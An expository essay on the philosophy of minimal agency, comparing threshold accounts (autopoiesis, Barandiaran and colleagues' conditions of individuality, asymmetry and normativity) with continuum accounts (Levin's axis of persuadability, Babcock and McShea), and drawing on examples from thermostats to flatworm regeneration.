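# Threshold and continuum accounts of minimal agency

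## What minimal agency means and why its lower limit is disputed

Minimal agency is the least that a system must have or do to count as an agent, leaving aside whether it has beliefs, intentions or consciousness. Philosophers, theoretical biologists and AI researchers largely agree that a person who decides to cross a road and does so is an agent, but they disagree about the lower limit. Some hold that a system must meet definite conditions to be an agent to any degree. Others hold that agency diminishes gradually through simpler and simpler systems, with no point that separates agents from everything else.

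Five cases illustrate the dispute over where agency begins. A rock rolls down a slope. A thermostat registers that a room has cooled and switches on the heater. A bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of sugar, which it then metabolises. A small wheeled robot drives round an arena and turns away from the walls. A chatbot receives a typed question and returns a paragraph. Hardly anyone thinks that the rock does anything, since the rolling happens to it. The other four are harder to classify because each responds to its surroundings in a way that depends on how it is built, and each can apparently get something wrong. But somebody else chose the temperature that the thermostat keeps, and the robot can go without power for a year undamaged. Of the four, only the bacterium would disintegrate if it stopped working. Much of the dispute is about whether that difference bears on agency.

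Ordinary speech is not much help here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, agents in the broadest sense are virtually everywhere, since any two things in a causal relation act on each other. People also attribute mental states on very little evidence. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers described animated shapes as if they had desires and intentions. A feeling that the robot "wants" to avoid the wall is therefore weak evidence that it does.

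### The standard conception and the engineering definitions

Philosophers of action usually begin with intentional action. Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963) established what is now called the standard conception, on which an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. If a woman turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is also her action, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which she meant to do. Davidson's work added a causal account, the standard theory. It holds that a movement is an intentional action when mental states that make it reasonable from the agent's point of view, such as a desire and a belief, or an intention, cause it in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to let go of the man hanging on his rope, and whose intention so unnerves him that his grip slackens. The slackening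 is not an action, because his intention did not cause it in the right way.

The bacterium falls short of this standard. Most defenders of the theory take beliefs to represent how things are and desires to represent how things should be, and they think an agent can combine the two in reasoning about what to do. A bacterium's movement toward sugar can be explained without such states. The sugar concentration alters how often its flagella change their direction of rotation, so its path drifts up the gradient. Davidson himself thought that beliefs and desires require language, which excludes all nonhuman animals. Other philosophers would ascribe them wherever they best explain the behaviour, but Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive that represents nothing can sometimes explain an animal's behaviour as well as a desire can.

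The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out an easy way to save the standard theory, which is to treat it as an account of one central kind of agency and allow that more basic kinds exist. This seems right, but it leaves the basic kinds undefined. Pacherie (2026) makes a related complaint in *Agency*, that a philosopher who takes human intentional action as the model will struggle to say anything positive about simpler forms. Daniel Dennett proposes a less demanding condition, that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so yields successful predictions. A bacterium meets this condition, and there is no obvious reason a machine could not.

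AI textbooks start near this lower end. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig count a thing as an agent if it "can be viewed as perceiving its environment" through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A software agent may take keystrokes as its sensory input and act by displaying text on a screen, so the chatbot qualifies. So does a pocket calculator that shows "4" after someone types "2 + 2 =", which is Russell and Norvig's own example. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents Situated in Environments*, part of another AI textbook, count both a thermostat and a whole society as agents. In the first edition of their book, the section *Agents* also listed the wind and gravity, the force that moves the rock, along with the dog and the worm. The second edition's list, in *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, omits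 the wind and gravity but keeps the lamp.

These definitions are meant to help people analyse and design systems, so it would be unfair to treat them as failed theories of minimal agency. Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysis and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. They think analysing a calculator as an agent would teach us almost nothing. Poole and Mackworth likewise say that whether an agent has purposes is a modelling assumption. An engineer might model a drug-sniffing dog as having purposes and another dog as part of the environment, which is enough for designing software.

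Such definitions cause trouble when they are used to decide what really acts. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed definitions from robotics and AI and found that most rely on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. For instance, the roboticist Pattie Maes defined an agent in 1994 as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment. To apply this definition to a thermostat, we would first have to know whether a thermostat tries to do anything, which is the question we wanted the definition to answer.

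### Threshold and continuum

On a threshold account, a system must meet stated conditions to be an agent at all, whereas on a continuum account, agency comes in degrees and no point divides agents from non-agents. A threshold theorist asks how much agency a thermostat has only if it first qualifies as an agent, while a continuum theorist asks only how much it has. Barandiaran and colleagues hold a threshold account, on which an agent must set its own boundary, modulate its own exchange with its surroundings, and do so by norms that arise from its own organisation. The biologist Michael Levin, by contrast, places systems on a single scale according to which kind of intervention changes their behaviour most efficiently.

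Most threshold authors accept degrees of agency above the threshold, so the labels can mislead. Barandiaran and colleagues present theirs as a definition of *minimal* agency and expect more complex types to build on it. They sketch how an agent's grasp of space might become more complex. A bacterium in a sugar gradient registers only a succession of stronger and weaker concentrations, not its own movement through space. A honeybee may find its way back to the hive by restoring an ordered series of retinal snapshots, in which case it would grasp sequence but not distance. Some insects, birds and mammals also use distances, and humans add an abstract, symbolic space. All of these are agents under the 2009 definition, though their agency differs enormously.

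Threshold and continuum accounts disagree about whether agency has a lower limit, and so about whether a thermostat has a little agency or none. Both accounts lead us to expect that agency is graded among organisms, so evidence that it is cannot decide between them. Showing how much more a person can do than a bacterium doesn't support the threshold account either.

Some biologists doubt that the notion is worth having. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne argue that the claim that physiological and developmental mechanisms, together with natural selection, cannot explain the agency of organisms is theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Their criticism does not by itself rule out a threshold for agency, because a bacterium could meet the conditions for agency even if ordinary mechanisms fully explained how it came to meet them. But it is a good reason not to treat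 "agent" as an explanation. Proponents of a threshold also accept Fulda's demand, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, that the ideas of purpose and norms implied by the word be given a basis in nature before science uses them.

### Self-maintaining systems

Threshold authors look for that basis in the physical organisation of living things, and a few ideas from physics and chemistry are needed to follow them. One is coupling, the mutual physical influence between a system and its environment. If S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment, then each changes at a rate that depends on both:

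dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

The two equations have the same form, so the labels could be swapped without loss, and nothing in the equations marks S as the agent. A rock exchanging heat with the air fits this description as well as a bacterium in a pond does. Unless everything is an agent, then, coupling alone cannot make something an agent.

The rock and the bacterium need different conditions to last. Once a rock in the shade reaches the temperature of its surroundings, it can stay as it is for a very long time with no net flow of energy through it. A system far from thermodynamic equilibrium, such as a candle flame, lasts only while matter and energy flow through it. The flame also helps to keep itself burning, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that fuels it. This is a rudimentary form of self-maintenance, the activity by which a system helps to sustain the processes that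 compose it.

A living cell goes much further. Its metabolism makes the catalysts it depends on, as well as the membrane that holds the ingredients together and regulates what passes in and out. Without this metabolic network and the membrane, few of the reactions would occur.

In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this kind of organisation autopoiesis, or self-production. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce and break down components. These components continuously regenerate the network that produces them and make the system a distinct unit in the domain where it exists. A flame builds no machinery or membrane, and the robot's driving does not produce its wheels or battery, so neither is autopoietic.

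Weber and Varela insist that autopoiesis is more than the self-organisation seen in convection patterns or in sets of reactions that speed up their own production. In their view, an autopoietic system is an individual with a stake in its own continuation. They also reserve the strict definition for the single cell, so it does not cover every organism. They write that an animal with many cells is not a larger autopoietic unit and owes its autonomy to its nervous system.

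In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant described an organism as a thing that is "cause and effect of itself". Its parts produce one another, and each exists for the sake of the others and of the whole, whereas an artefact serves a purpose outside itself. Kant held that the way our minds work compels us to judge organisms as purposive, but he left open whether the purposes are really there. The philosopher Hans Jonas, writing from the 1950s onwards, thought that they are. He started from metabolism. An organism keeps its form while constantly exchanging its matter, so its existence depends on what it does, and it can fail to do it. Jonas argued that we recognise this striving in a bacterium because we know it from our own case. Weber and Varela combined Jonas's philosophy with autopoiesis, which they believed supplied the empirical theory of self-production it had lacked, and concluded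 that purpose is a real feature of organisms. In an example of Varela's, sucrose becomes food only when a bacterium swims up the gradient and uses the molecule to go on existing. Present-day organisational theorists also depart from Kant, and *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes how they treat biological purpose as a natural fact about systems that maintain and determine themselves.

Jonas took the least secure step in this history. He appealed to each reader's own experience of being alive, and a critic who remembers Heider and Simmel's animated shapes may suspect that he was projecting. Weber and Varela also move very quickly from self-production to sensation and a subjective point of view, which is far more than minimal agency needs. Barandiaran and colleagues place themselves in the same tradition but require less for agency. They try to derive individuality and norms from a cell's organisation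 without crediting the cell with beliefs or motivations.

### Where the two sides part

Threshold theorists accuse their opponents of overattribution, which means calling something an agent when it is not one. If agency has no lower limit, it is hard to see what excludes thermostats, or even lamps and the wind. A continuum theorist can accept that these things have agency and reply that they have very little of it. Threshold accounts may face the same objection, because conditions meant to exclude thermostats may still admit things that few people would call agents.

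Continuum theorists reply that such a threshold is arbitrary. Researchers now simulate and synthesise protocells, simple chemical systems with some features of living cells, and a line drawn somewhere between a mixture of reactions and a bacterium may reflect the intuitions of whoever drew it more than any break in nature. Barandiaran and colleagues raise this worry about their own account when they ask whether their conditions are just an "ad-hoc list". They answer that a single kind of organisation gives rise to all of the conditions, but if it does not, the charge of arbitrariness is hard to rebut.

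The remaining question is how much an agent's status depends on the observer. A clock counts as one thing because people use it to tell the time. Jonas said that an artefact gets its identity from the people who recognise it, while an organism has an identity of its own. If Jonas was right, whether something is an agent does not depend on who is looking. But a scientist still has to decide which processes to include when describing a cell, and the result might reflect that choice. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an ideal definition would let us take a model with unlabelled variables, identify the system, its environment and its norms almost automatically, and tell whether the system is operating as an agent. They admit that their own definition is not yet complete.

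## The continuum view: agency by degrees with no lower limit

Levin, who studies regeneration and embryonic development at Tufts University, thinks agency has no lower limit. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (TAME), Levin (2022) puts clocks, thermostats, worms and people on a single scale and relies on experiments to determine where each belongs. His framework covers cognition, agency and what he calls Selves, and he switches freely between the three terms. By cognition he means whatever processing connects a system's perception to its action. He mostly sets consciousness aside, so the scale can reasonably be read as an account of minimal agency. He considers pursuing goals the core of being a Self, and he takes his notion of a goal from 1940s cybernetics.

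### Goals as error correction

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts that the project failed but led Wiener to see purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

They worked the idea out with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by looking only at what goes into an object and what comes out, and deliberately ignored its internal structure. A thrown stone is passive, because all its energy comes from the throw. Active behaviour is purposeful when it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", such as a torpedo's hitting a ship. They reserved the word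 "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. Writing x for the current state and x* for the goal, we can express the simplest case as

dx/dt = −k(x − x*), with k > 0

x falls when it is above x* and rises when it is below, and its rate of change shrinks to zero as it approaches x*. Engineers call x* the setpoint. The temperature of a room with a good heating system roughly follows this equation, but the equation doesn't depend on what the system is made of.

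A homing torpedo is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because it has no final condition to work towards. Rosenblueth and his co-authors also ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to anticipate the paths of both the stone and the target. They also noticed that a machine with badly damped feedback swings past its target by more each time, much as patients with disease of the cerebellum do when they bring a glass of water to their lips.

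This scheme is a series of yes-or-no distinctions, although Levin cites it as an early continuum. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that each distinction arbitrarily singles out one interesting feature. The clock and the thrown stone both fall outside the purposeful class, so under this scheme neither has any purpose. Levin could still take from the 1943 paper a definition of a goal that fits both machines and organisms.

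### From Dennett's stances to Levin's toolkits

He took from Dennett the idea that agency shows itself in successful prediction. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predict that it will act on them.

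Dennett holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if attributing beliefs and desires to it reliably predicts its behavior. He finds that this strategy works on people, clams, chess computers and, more modestly, thermostats. It even works on apple trees, since a grower in a place with late spring storms should choose varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come.

Dennett thinks belief is objective, but that only someone who adopts the intentional strategy can detect it. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces his illustration. A Martian without the strategy might chart every physical path that leads to some human event, but would still be astonished that an Earthling had predicted the event by thinking about what people want and believe.

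Levin calls his approach a variant of Dennett's intentional stance. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) proposed "a continuum of how much agency any system has" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020) and rejected the view that humans have real goals and everything else has only metaphorical ones.

Still, Levin departs from the Dennett of 1981 in several ways. Dennett asks whether we can predict a system, while Levin also asks whether we can change it, and by what means. Levin's test is harder, because a description may fit everything a system has done without showing how to make it do something else. Dennett starts by assuming rationality and then revises downward, whereas rationality matters only at the far end of Levin's scale. Levin is also less of a realist. In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, he describes terms such as "machine" and "learning agent" as frames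 that people use to organise their dealings with a system, and he denies that any of them captures a uniquely true reality.

### The axis of persuadability

Levin calls his scale the axis of persuadability and marks four points on it, with a continuous range of cases between them.

At one end of the continuum is a mechanical clock. Nobody can reward it or reason with it, so anyone who wants it to run differently must alter its mechanism, which requires detailed knowledge of how it works. Further along is a simple homeostatic circuit, such as a thermostat's, which keeps some quantity near a setpoint. To change what it does, we need to know how to read and rewrite the setpoint, but not how the circuit reaches it. In the equation above, we would change only x*. An animal can learn, so a trainer need only supply rewards and punishments, and the animal's nervous system adjusts its own goals. At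 the far end, a person may give up a plan or a whole set of values after hearing a good argument. The sound of the argument delivers very little energy, and the listener's own thinking produces nearly all of the change.

To place a system, we try different methods on it and compare what each one yields with what it costs. Levin describes this comparison as a ratio:

(prediction and control gained) / (effort and knowledge put in)

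The system has the same place on the continuum as the method with the best ratio. The ratio is stated in words, without units, so it works better for ranking two methods on one system than for comparing a worm with a thermostat.

Levin's example is a pigeon that has to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. If we treated the bird as clockwork, we would have to connect to individual neurons, decode what it sees, and drive other neurons to make it walk to a button and press it. He doubts that anyone alive today will see this done. Training the pigeon already works, and people trained animals for thousands of years while knowing nothing about brains.

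In Levin's view, neither a system's material nor its origin determines its place on the axis. In models, gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes that switch one another on and off, show several kinds of learning, including associating one stimulus with another. These networks look mechanical, and biologists usually assume that altering one requires changing its genes or connections. Levin suggests that doctors might instead use the networks' capacity to learn by giving drugs in timed pulses. If that works in patients, the networks belong further along the axis than most biologists have assumed.

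### Two-headed flatworms

Levin's laboratory has looked for such surprises mainly in growing tissue. A planarian is a flatworm that can regrow from a fragment, and the growth stops once the worm is complete. If this process is clockwork, an experimenter should have to change the machinery to change the outcome, but if it is more like a thermostat, the experimenter should be able to rewrite a setpoint without altering the genome.

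Durant, Morokuma and colleagues reported a result of the second sort in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017). They cut the heads and tails off planarians and put the trunks into a solution of octanol, which blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells pass electrical signals. After three days they moved the trunks to spring water, and on day 21 they counted the heads on each. Of 593 trunks, 25% had grown a head at each end, 72% looked normal, and about 3% had no eyes and no definite shape.

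The team first thought the drug had failed to affect the normal-looking worms. But when they cut 155 of these worms again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the original operation, 23% regrew with two heads. Octanol washes out of the tissue within a day, so it could no longer have been acting. The two-headed worms were more stable, and all 100 that the team cut again regrew both heads.

Durant and colleagues then looked for differences between the normal-looking worms and untreated ones. They found none in anatomy, in the head and tail genes they checked, or in the distribution of stem cells, but they did find one in voltage. In the worms that went on to grow two heads, the cells near the tail were less negative inside than those of untreated worms, as head cells normally are.

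If the voltage pattern controls the outcome, reversing it should bring back the single head. The team cut 102 two-headed worms and gave them a drug that makes cells more negative inside. Of these, 34% regrew with one head and kept that form through at least four more rounds of cutting, while every worm in the control group stayed two-headed. The same drug reduced the share of normal-looking worms that grew a second head from about a quarter to 1%.

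A brief treatment that doesn't alter the genes can therefore change what a worm builds for months afterwards, and another treatment can change it back. This is roughly what rewriting a setpoint would look like. But the control is unreliable. Octanol can give one worm two heads and its clone only one, and the reset failed in about two thirds of cases. The voltage dye also shows only the outermost layers of cells, so the team could not tell which cells store the pattern.

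A light switch also stays where someone leaves it, and nobody thinks it has a goal. Durant and colleagues compare the voltage pattern to a switch with two stable states. To call the pattern a setpoint, we need evidence that the tissue corrects errors on the way to a particular form. Levin's group found some in frogs when they made tadpoles whose eyes, nostrils and jaws were in the wrong places. The organs moved by abnormal routes, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped when they had formed a largely normal frog's face.

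Another objection is that a drug aimed at ion channels is just the clock repairer's method on a smaller scale. Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* answers that the researchers know which channels to target only because they know which voltage pattern they want, and that very different channels and ions will do as long as they produce the right voltage. This reply is fair, because if many different molecular changes have the same effect, a description in terms of voltage captures something that a list of the molecules would miss.

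Planarians are alive, so experiments on them don't show whether agency has a lower limit. The experiments do support Levin's claim that the axis helps biologists make discoveries. He argues against a threshold on other grounds.

### Against a bright line

One argument for the continuum view comes from evolution. Every animal with preferences and plans descends from much simpler organisms through a long series of small changes, and Levin finds it implausible that parents without true cognition ever had offspring with it. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he makes a parallel point about individual lives, reminding readers that each of them was once an unfertilised egg cell, "a little blob of chemistry and physics", and that there is no clean dividing line between that cell and an adult mind. Threshold theorists can reply that a gradual change may still lead from one kind of thing to another,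 but they then need to explain what changes.

Both arguments are much stronger against a high threshold, such as having a brain or language, than against a low one, such as being alive. An egg cell is alive, and so were all of an animal's ancestors, back to the first cells. Someone who counts every living cell as an agent can therefore accept everything Levin says about parents and embryos and still deny that a thermostat is an agent. They face the difficulty only at the origin of life, where chemistry gradually became cells.

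Levin's argument from engineering reaches further because it connects the living with the non-living. Researchers have already linked animal brains and cultured neurons to robots, and Levin expects them to be able to build hybrids with any proportion of living tissue to machinery. A human brain with a chip that drives assistive devices is at one extreme, and a robot with a few human brain cells is at the other. Levin thinks that if the human has true preferences and an ordinary robot has none, no specific number of added cells could mark the point where the robot begins to have them. He adds that people cannot agree even about natural cases such as fish, single cells or mitochondria, the structures inside cells that were once independent organisms.

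The hybrids are a serious problem for the view that agency depends on living material, but less of a problem for the view that it depends on organisation, because we can know the percentage of living cells in a robot without knowing whether the whole robot maintains itself.

Levin also thinks a single scale would explain more. He remarks that Newton used the same word for the force on falling objects and the force on the moon, and that science would have lost a powerful unification if he had used two. The comparison works only if there is a single quantity to find, as there was for Newton, and people who think agency is graded do not agree on what that quantity is.

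### Agency as internal control

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, hold that agency comes in degrees and that non-living things can have it, but they base the degrees on a system's structure. They begin with two signs that a thing is goal-directed: it tends to return to its path after a disturbance, and it can find that path from different starting points. They explain both signs by a larger surrounding structure, or field, that guides the thing. For example, a dung beetle leaving a dung pile steers by polarised light in the sky, and it cannot find its way when experimenters fit it with a shield that blocks its view upwards. By this standard even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it to the bottom.

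On this view, a system has agency to the extent that the fields guiding it lie inside it. Babcock and McShea imagine a swimmer whom a rip current drags out to sea, and another who swims out to get away from noisy children. Both end up far from the shore, but only the second is moved by states of her own brain. They use "control" in a thin sense, in which A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in B. A system generally has more agency when it has more nested levels of control and more of these hierarchies running in parallel. A bacterium has a little agency, a beetle has more, and a human has far more. A hurricane also has some, because the rotation of the whole storm directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

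Babcock and McShea therefore hold, oddly, that the bacterium has more agency when there is no sugar gradient and it swims about aimlessly, because nothing outside it is then steering it. They count this as a virtue of their account, even though the bacterium will starve, because they think organisms thrive by giving up some control to their surroundings. Levin would probably disagree, because he measures a system's intelligence by how well it reaches favourable states. If two continuum accounts can rank the same bacterium in opposite ways, agency does not yet have an agreed measure, as gravity does.

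Babcock and McShea's scale and Levin's may also both have a lower limit. Babcock and McShea write in one place that the falling rock has little agency, and in another that it is clearly not an agent. If agency is control by internal levels, a thing with no internal levels should have no agency, so their scale would have a lower limit, though a very low one. Levin comes closer to a pure continuum. He proposes simple homeostatic circuits as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, but he also says that a minimal goal-directedness runs through all of physics. Even so, the clock on his axis can be changed only by rewiring, and it is hard to say how that differs from not being persuadable at all.

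### The guard against overattribution

A view with no lower limit needs some way to stop people from attributing minds to simple devices. Levin's test is practical: a system's place on the axis should help us predict and control it. If we place a thermostat too near the human end, we credit it with hopes and dreams but predict and control it no better than before. We still have to turn the dial to warm the room, because arguing with the thermostat has no effect. If we place a system too near the clock end, we make the opposite mistake and tinker with its parts when an easier method would have worked.

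A thermos flask has even less claim to agency than a thermostat. Basic thermodynamics predicts its behaviour at least as well as any theory of how it "knows" whether to keep its contents hot or cold, and no such theory helps anyone build a better thermos. By contrast, Newton's laws alone are not enough to predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* contains a similar test called the unity condition. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food brings together behaviour that would otherwise seem unrelated. The test would count against ascribing wants to a simple thermostat, since one mechanism explains why the switch closes each time.

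Levin thinks most scientists worry too much about overestimating mental capacities. Many follow Morgan's Canon, a rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental capacity when a lower one will do. He objects that overlooking a capacity has drawbacks too. The planarian experiments give his objection some support, because a biologist who was sure that tissue could not store a rewritable pattern would have had little reason to cut the normal-looking worms a second time.

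Levin's guard against overattribution rules out treating a thermostat as a person, or even as a pigeon, but it still allows treating it as an agent. When critics object that thermostats surely have no goals or preferences, Levin replies that true goals and preferences must have evolved from primitive versions, and that a simple homeostatic circuit is an ideal candidate for one. A threshold theorist would say that calling a thermostat an agent is already overattribution. Better predictions could not settle this disagreement, because both sides expect exactly the same behavior from the thermostat.

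Lightning is a harder case for the guard. Dennett describes an electrician who worked out how to protect a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can sometimes be tricked into taking the second-best. A physicist could make more exact predictions from electrical theory, but would have to learn the theory first. Since Levin's ratio is less favorable the more knowledge a method requires, the electrician might have good reason to place lightning further along the axis than the physicist does. Levin accepts that placements depend on the observer and that later experiments may revise them.

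The test also becomes looser towards the human end of the continuum. Levin says that he aims to predict and control simpler systems, but that with more sophisticated ones the emphasis shifts to a relationship in which each party is open to being changed by the other. It is much harder to measure whether such a relationship is going well than whether a worm has grown a second head. The test is therefore least exact for systems that can hold a conversation, and Levin considers it premature to say where any given AI belongs.

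## Three conditions for agency: individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Levin classifies a system by what an outsider can get it to do. Barandiaran and colleagues ask instead how the system is organised, because they regard behaviour alone as weak grounds for calling something an agent. They draw on *Ascriptional and ‘genuine’ autonomy* (2008), where Rohde and Stewart argue that human judgement is fallible and that we can strengthen it by forming a serious hypothesis about the mechanism that makes something seem intelligent or autonomous. Rohde and Stewart call the result "fortified ascription" and do not expect it to be a truth independent of every observer. They contrast it with the Turing test, in which a judge sees only typed replies, and with Dennett's intentional stance.

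Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) begin by describing an agent, in terms meant to be uncontroversial, as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in a particular environment. They draw three conditions from this description. The system must be distinct from its surroundings (individuality), it must be an active source of its interactions with them (interactional asymmetry), and what it does must be able to succeed or fail by a standard of its own (normativity). They argue that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient, mostly by appealing to what people would ordinarily call an action. They found it very difficult to conceive of a system that met all three and was not an agent. This is an argument from intuition, and they accept that the definition may need revision once researchers have tried it on models and experiments.

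### Individuality

In a uniform volume of gas, nothing separates a system from its environment. Where there are separate components, an observer can still group them in any number of ways. We might call a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp a "workplace", but no process holds these things together or separates them from the rest of the office. Gravity holds the planets together, yet Barandiaran and colleagues think that only convention settles what belongs to a planetary system. They say much the same of robots. People usually treat a robot as one thing because its parts form a single moving body and it performs well by a standard that its designer or an observer finds useful.

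Jonas described the difference in a 1968 essay. People give an artefact its identity, and it keeps that identity only as long as they remember it and pass the memory on. The artefact's identity therefore depends on the identity of the people who remember it. Their identity must be of a different kind, which Jonas described as "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

Barandiaran and colleagues turn this contrast into a regress argument. If every agent got its identity from an observer who drew a line around it, that observer, being an agent too, would need a second observer, who would need a third, and so on. This would never explain how there came to be any agents. Something that distinguished itself from its surroundings without an observer would stop the regress, and they follow Jonas in thinking that organisms do this. They conclude that every agent must define its own identity, although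 the regress would stop even if only some agents did.

A cell meets the individuality condition by continually rebuilding its metabolic network and its membrane. In doing so it also defines its environment, because the way its reactions fit together determines which outside chemicals it needs and which can affect it. The environment is therefore more than whatever lies outside a boundary drawn by a biologist. This does not make the cell self-sufficient. Barandiaran and colleagues add that an agent may owe its development and evolution to a community of other agents, and that no self-defined identity arises in isolation.

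### Why energy and statistics do not capture asymmetry

An individual exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, as everything does, but an agent must also be a source of activity. When people say that the sun rises, for example, they don't think it is doing anything. It is difficult to say in what sense an agent is a source of activity.

The theorists Stuart Kauffman, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno propose using energy to distinguish what a cell does from what happens to it. A cell links reactions that release energy to reactions that consume it, and so performs work that would not happen spontaneously. On this view, a cell acts when it pumps ions across its membrane, but not when water floods in and bursts it.

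Barandiaran and colleagues use the example of a gliding bird to object to the idea that an agent must supply most of the energy for its actions. The wind supplies nearly all the energy and the bird only moves its wings slightly, yet it reaches the place it was heading for, and gliding there seems to be something it does. The energy requirement would make this a doubtful case of agency. We could reply that the small wing movements cause the flight towards the target, but this sense of "cause" has little to do with the amount of energy spent.

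Asymmetry can also be defined statistically. If changes in a system regularly come before changes in its environment and help to predict them, we might call the system the source of the interaction. The usual measures assume that the data's statistical properties stay constant over time and that the relationships are not strongly non-linear, but these assumptions often fail. Barandiaran and colleagues also compare someone who dives off a cliff into the sea with someone who falls off it. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, so except for a split second at the edge, the two are physically almost the same, though one is an action and the other an accident. They concede that a large sample of nearly identical descents might reveal the difference. The example therefore shows that statistical measures are often impractical, but perhaps not that they are wrong in principle.

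### The equations for modulation

Their own proposal is weaker than causation. An agent modulates its coupling, which means that it changes some of the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They write this as three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The first two lines are the familiar symmetrical equations for coupling with one addition, Q. It stands for all the conditions and constraints that shape the exchange, including those inside the system and the environment.

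The asymmetry is in the third line. Here p is the part of Q that the agent can alter, and Δp is the alteration. The rule that produces it, H, is a function of S alone, so the change in conditions depends on the state of the system and not on the state of the environment. T is the interval during which the rule applies. Outside that interval, the first two equations may be the only ones that apply.

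Before the jump, the diver interacts with solid ground. A sequence of muscle movements, which are changes in S, removes that support and starts the free fall. The diver contributes almost nothing else to the fall. The same movements on a lawn would produce a small hop, because the rest of Q would be different.

A leaky cell makes a simpler case. Let S and E be the concentrations of some dissolved substance inside and outside the cell, and suppose for simplicity that the two volumes are equal. The substance leaks through the membrane at a rate that depends on the difference:

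dS/dt = k(E − S)

dE/dt = k(S − E)

Swapping S and E gives the same pair of equations, so the equations don't single out the cell. The constant k measures how permeable the membrane is. As long as k is fixed, the cell is only undergoing a leak. If the cell closes channels in its membrane when S gets too high, k falls because of something in the cell, and the cell has modulated the coupling even though it hasn't pushed any molecules.

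The environment can also change these conditions, as when a gust of wind knocks a walker off a cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore say that the environment "typically" does not modulate the coupling, whereas an agent modulates it systematically and repeatedly. The agent need not do this all the time, and in an extreme case it may only be able to break off the interaction.

Barandiaran, the lead author of the 2009 paper, has since renamed the condition "causal asymmetry". In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), he illustrates it by the difference between jumping and being pushed by the wind. The new name fits awkwardly with the 2009 paper, which used modulation because causation was too troublesome. The new name also seems to cover more cases. Barandiaran grants that a tornado has a genuine causal asymmetry, since it wrecks whatever is in its path, but wrecking things is not obviously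 a way of modulating a coupling. He still describes action as modulation in accordance with a norm, and he does not count the tornado as a full agent because it can do nothing to keep itself going when the weather changes.

### Normativity and precariousness

The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in her body, which is an individual, but we don't regard them as something she does. Barandiaran and colleagues say the missing element is a norm. The tremors modulate her interaction with the world but don't regulate it, because regulation is modulation that aims to satisfy some condition. McGann's *Situated Agency* likewise says that actions, unlike mere behaviour, "can succeed or fail".

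Planets cannot fail in this way. If a planet departs from its predicted orbit, the astronomers have made a mistake or overlooked some other body, and the planet has not broken the law of gravitation. A bacterium that swims into poison breaks no physical law either, but something has gone wrong for the bacterium. To identify what has gone wrong, we need to know both the laws of physics and what a bacterium requires, which is a fact about how that kind of system is organised. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably in such minimal cases, since a limit to respect and a state to reach are both conditions that a process has to meet.

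They derive the norm from precariousness, the tendency of a system's component processes to stop unless the whole keeps sustaining them. Barandiaran illustrates the idea with a schematic protocell that runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside and W is waste. M molecules assemble into a membrane around the network. Each full cycle consumes one unit of F and turns one A into two, so the network makes more of itself as long as food arrives.

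B must produce M fast enough to replace membrane molecules as they decay, or the cell will disintegrate. The membrane must let F in slowly enough that the cell does not burst, but quickly enough to keep the cycle going. These limits follow from how the parts of the network depend on one another, not from a purpose that a chemist chose for the cell. Together they make up the cell's viability conditions, the range of states within which it can go on existing.

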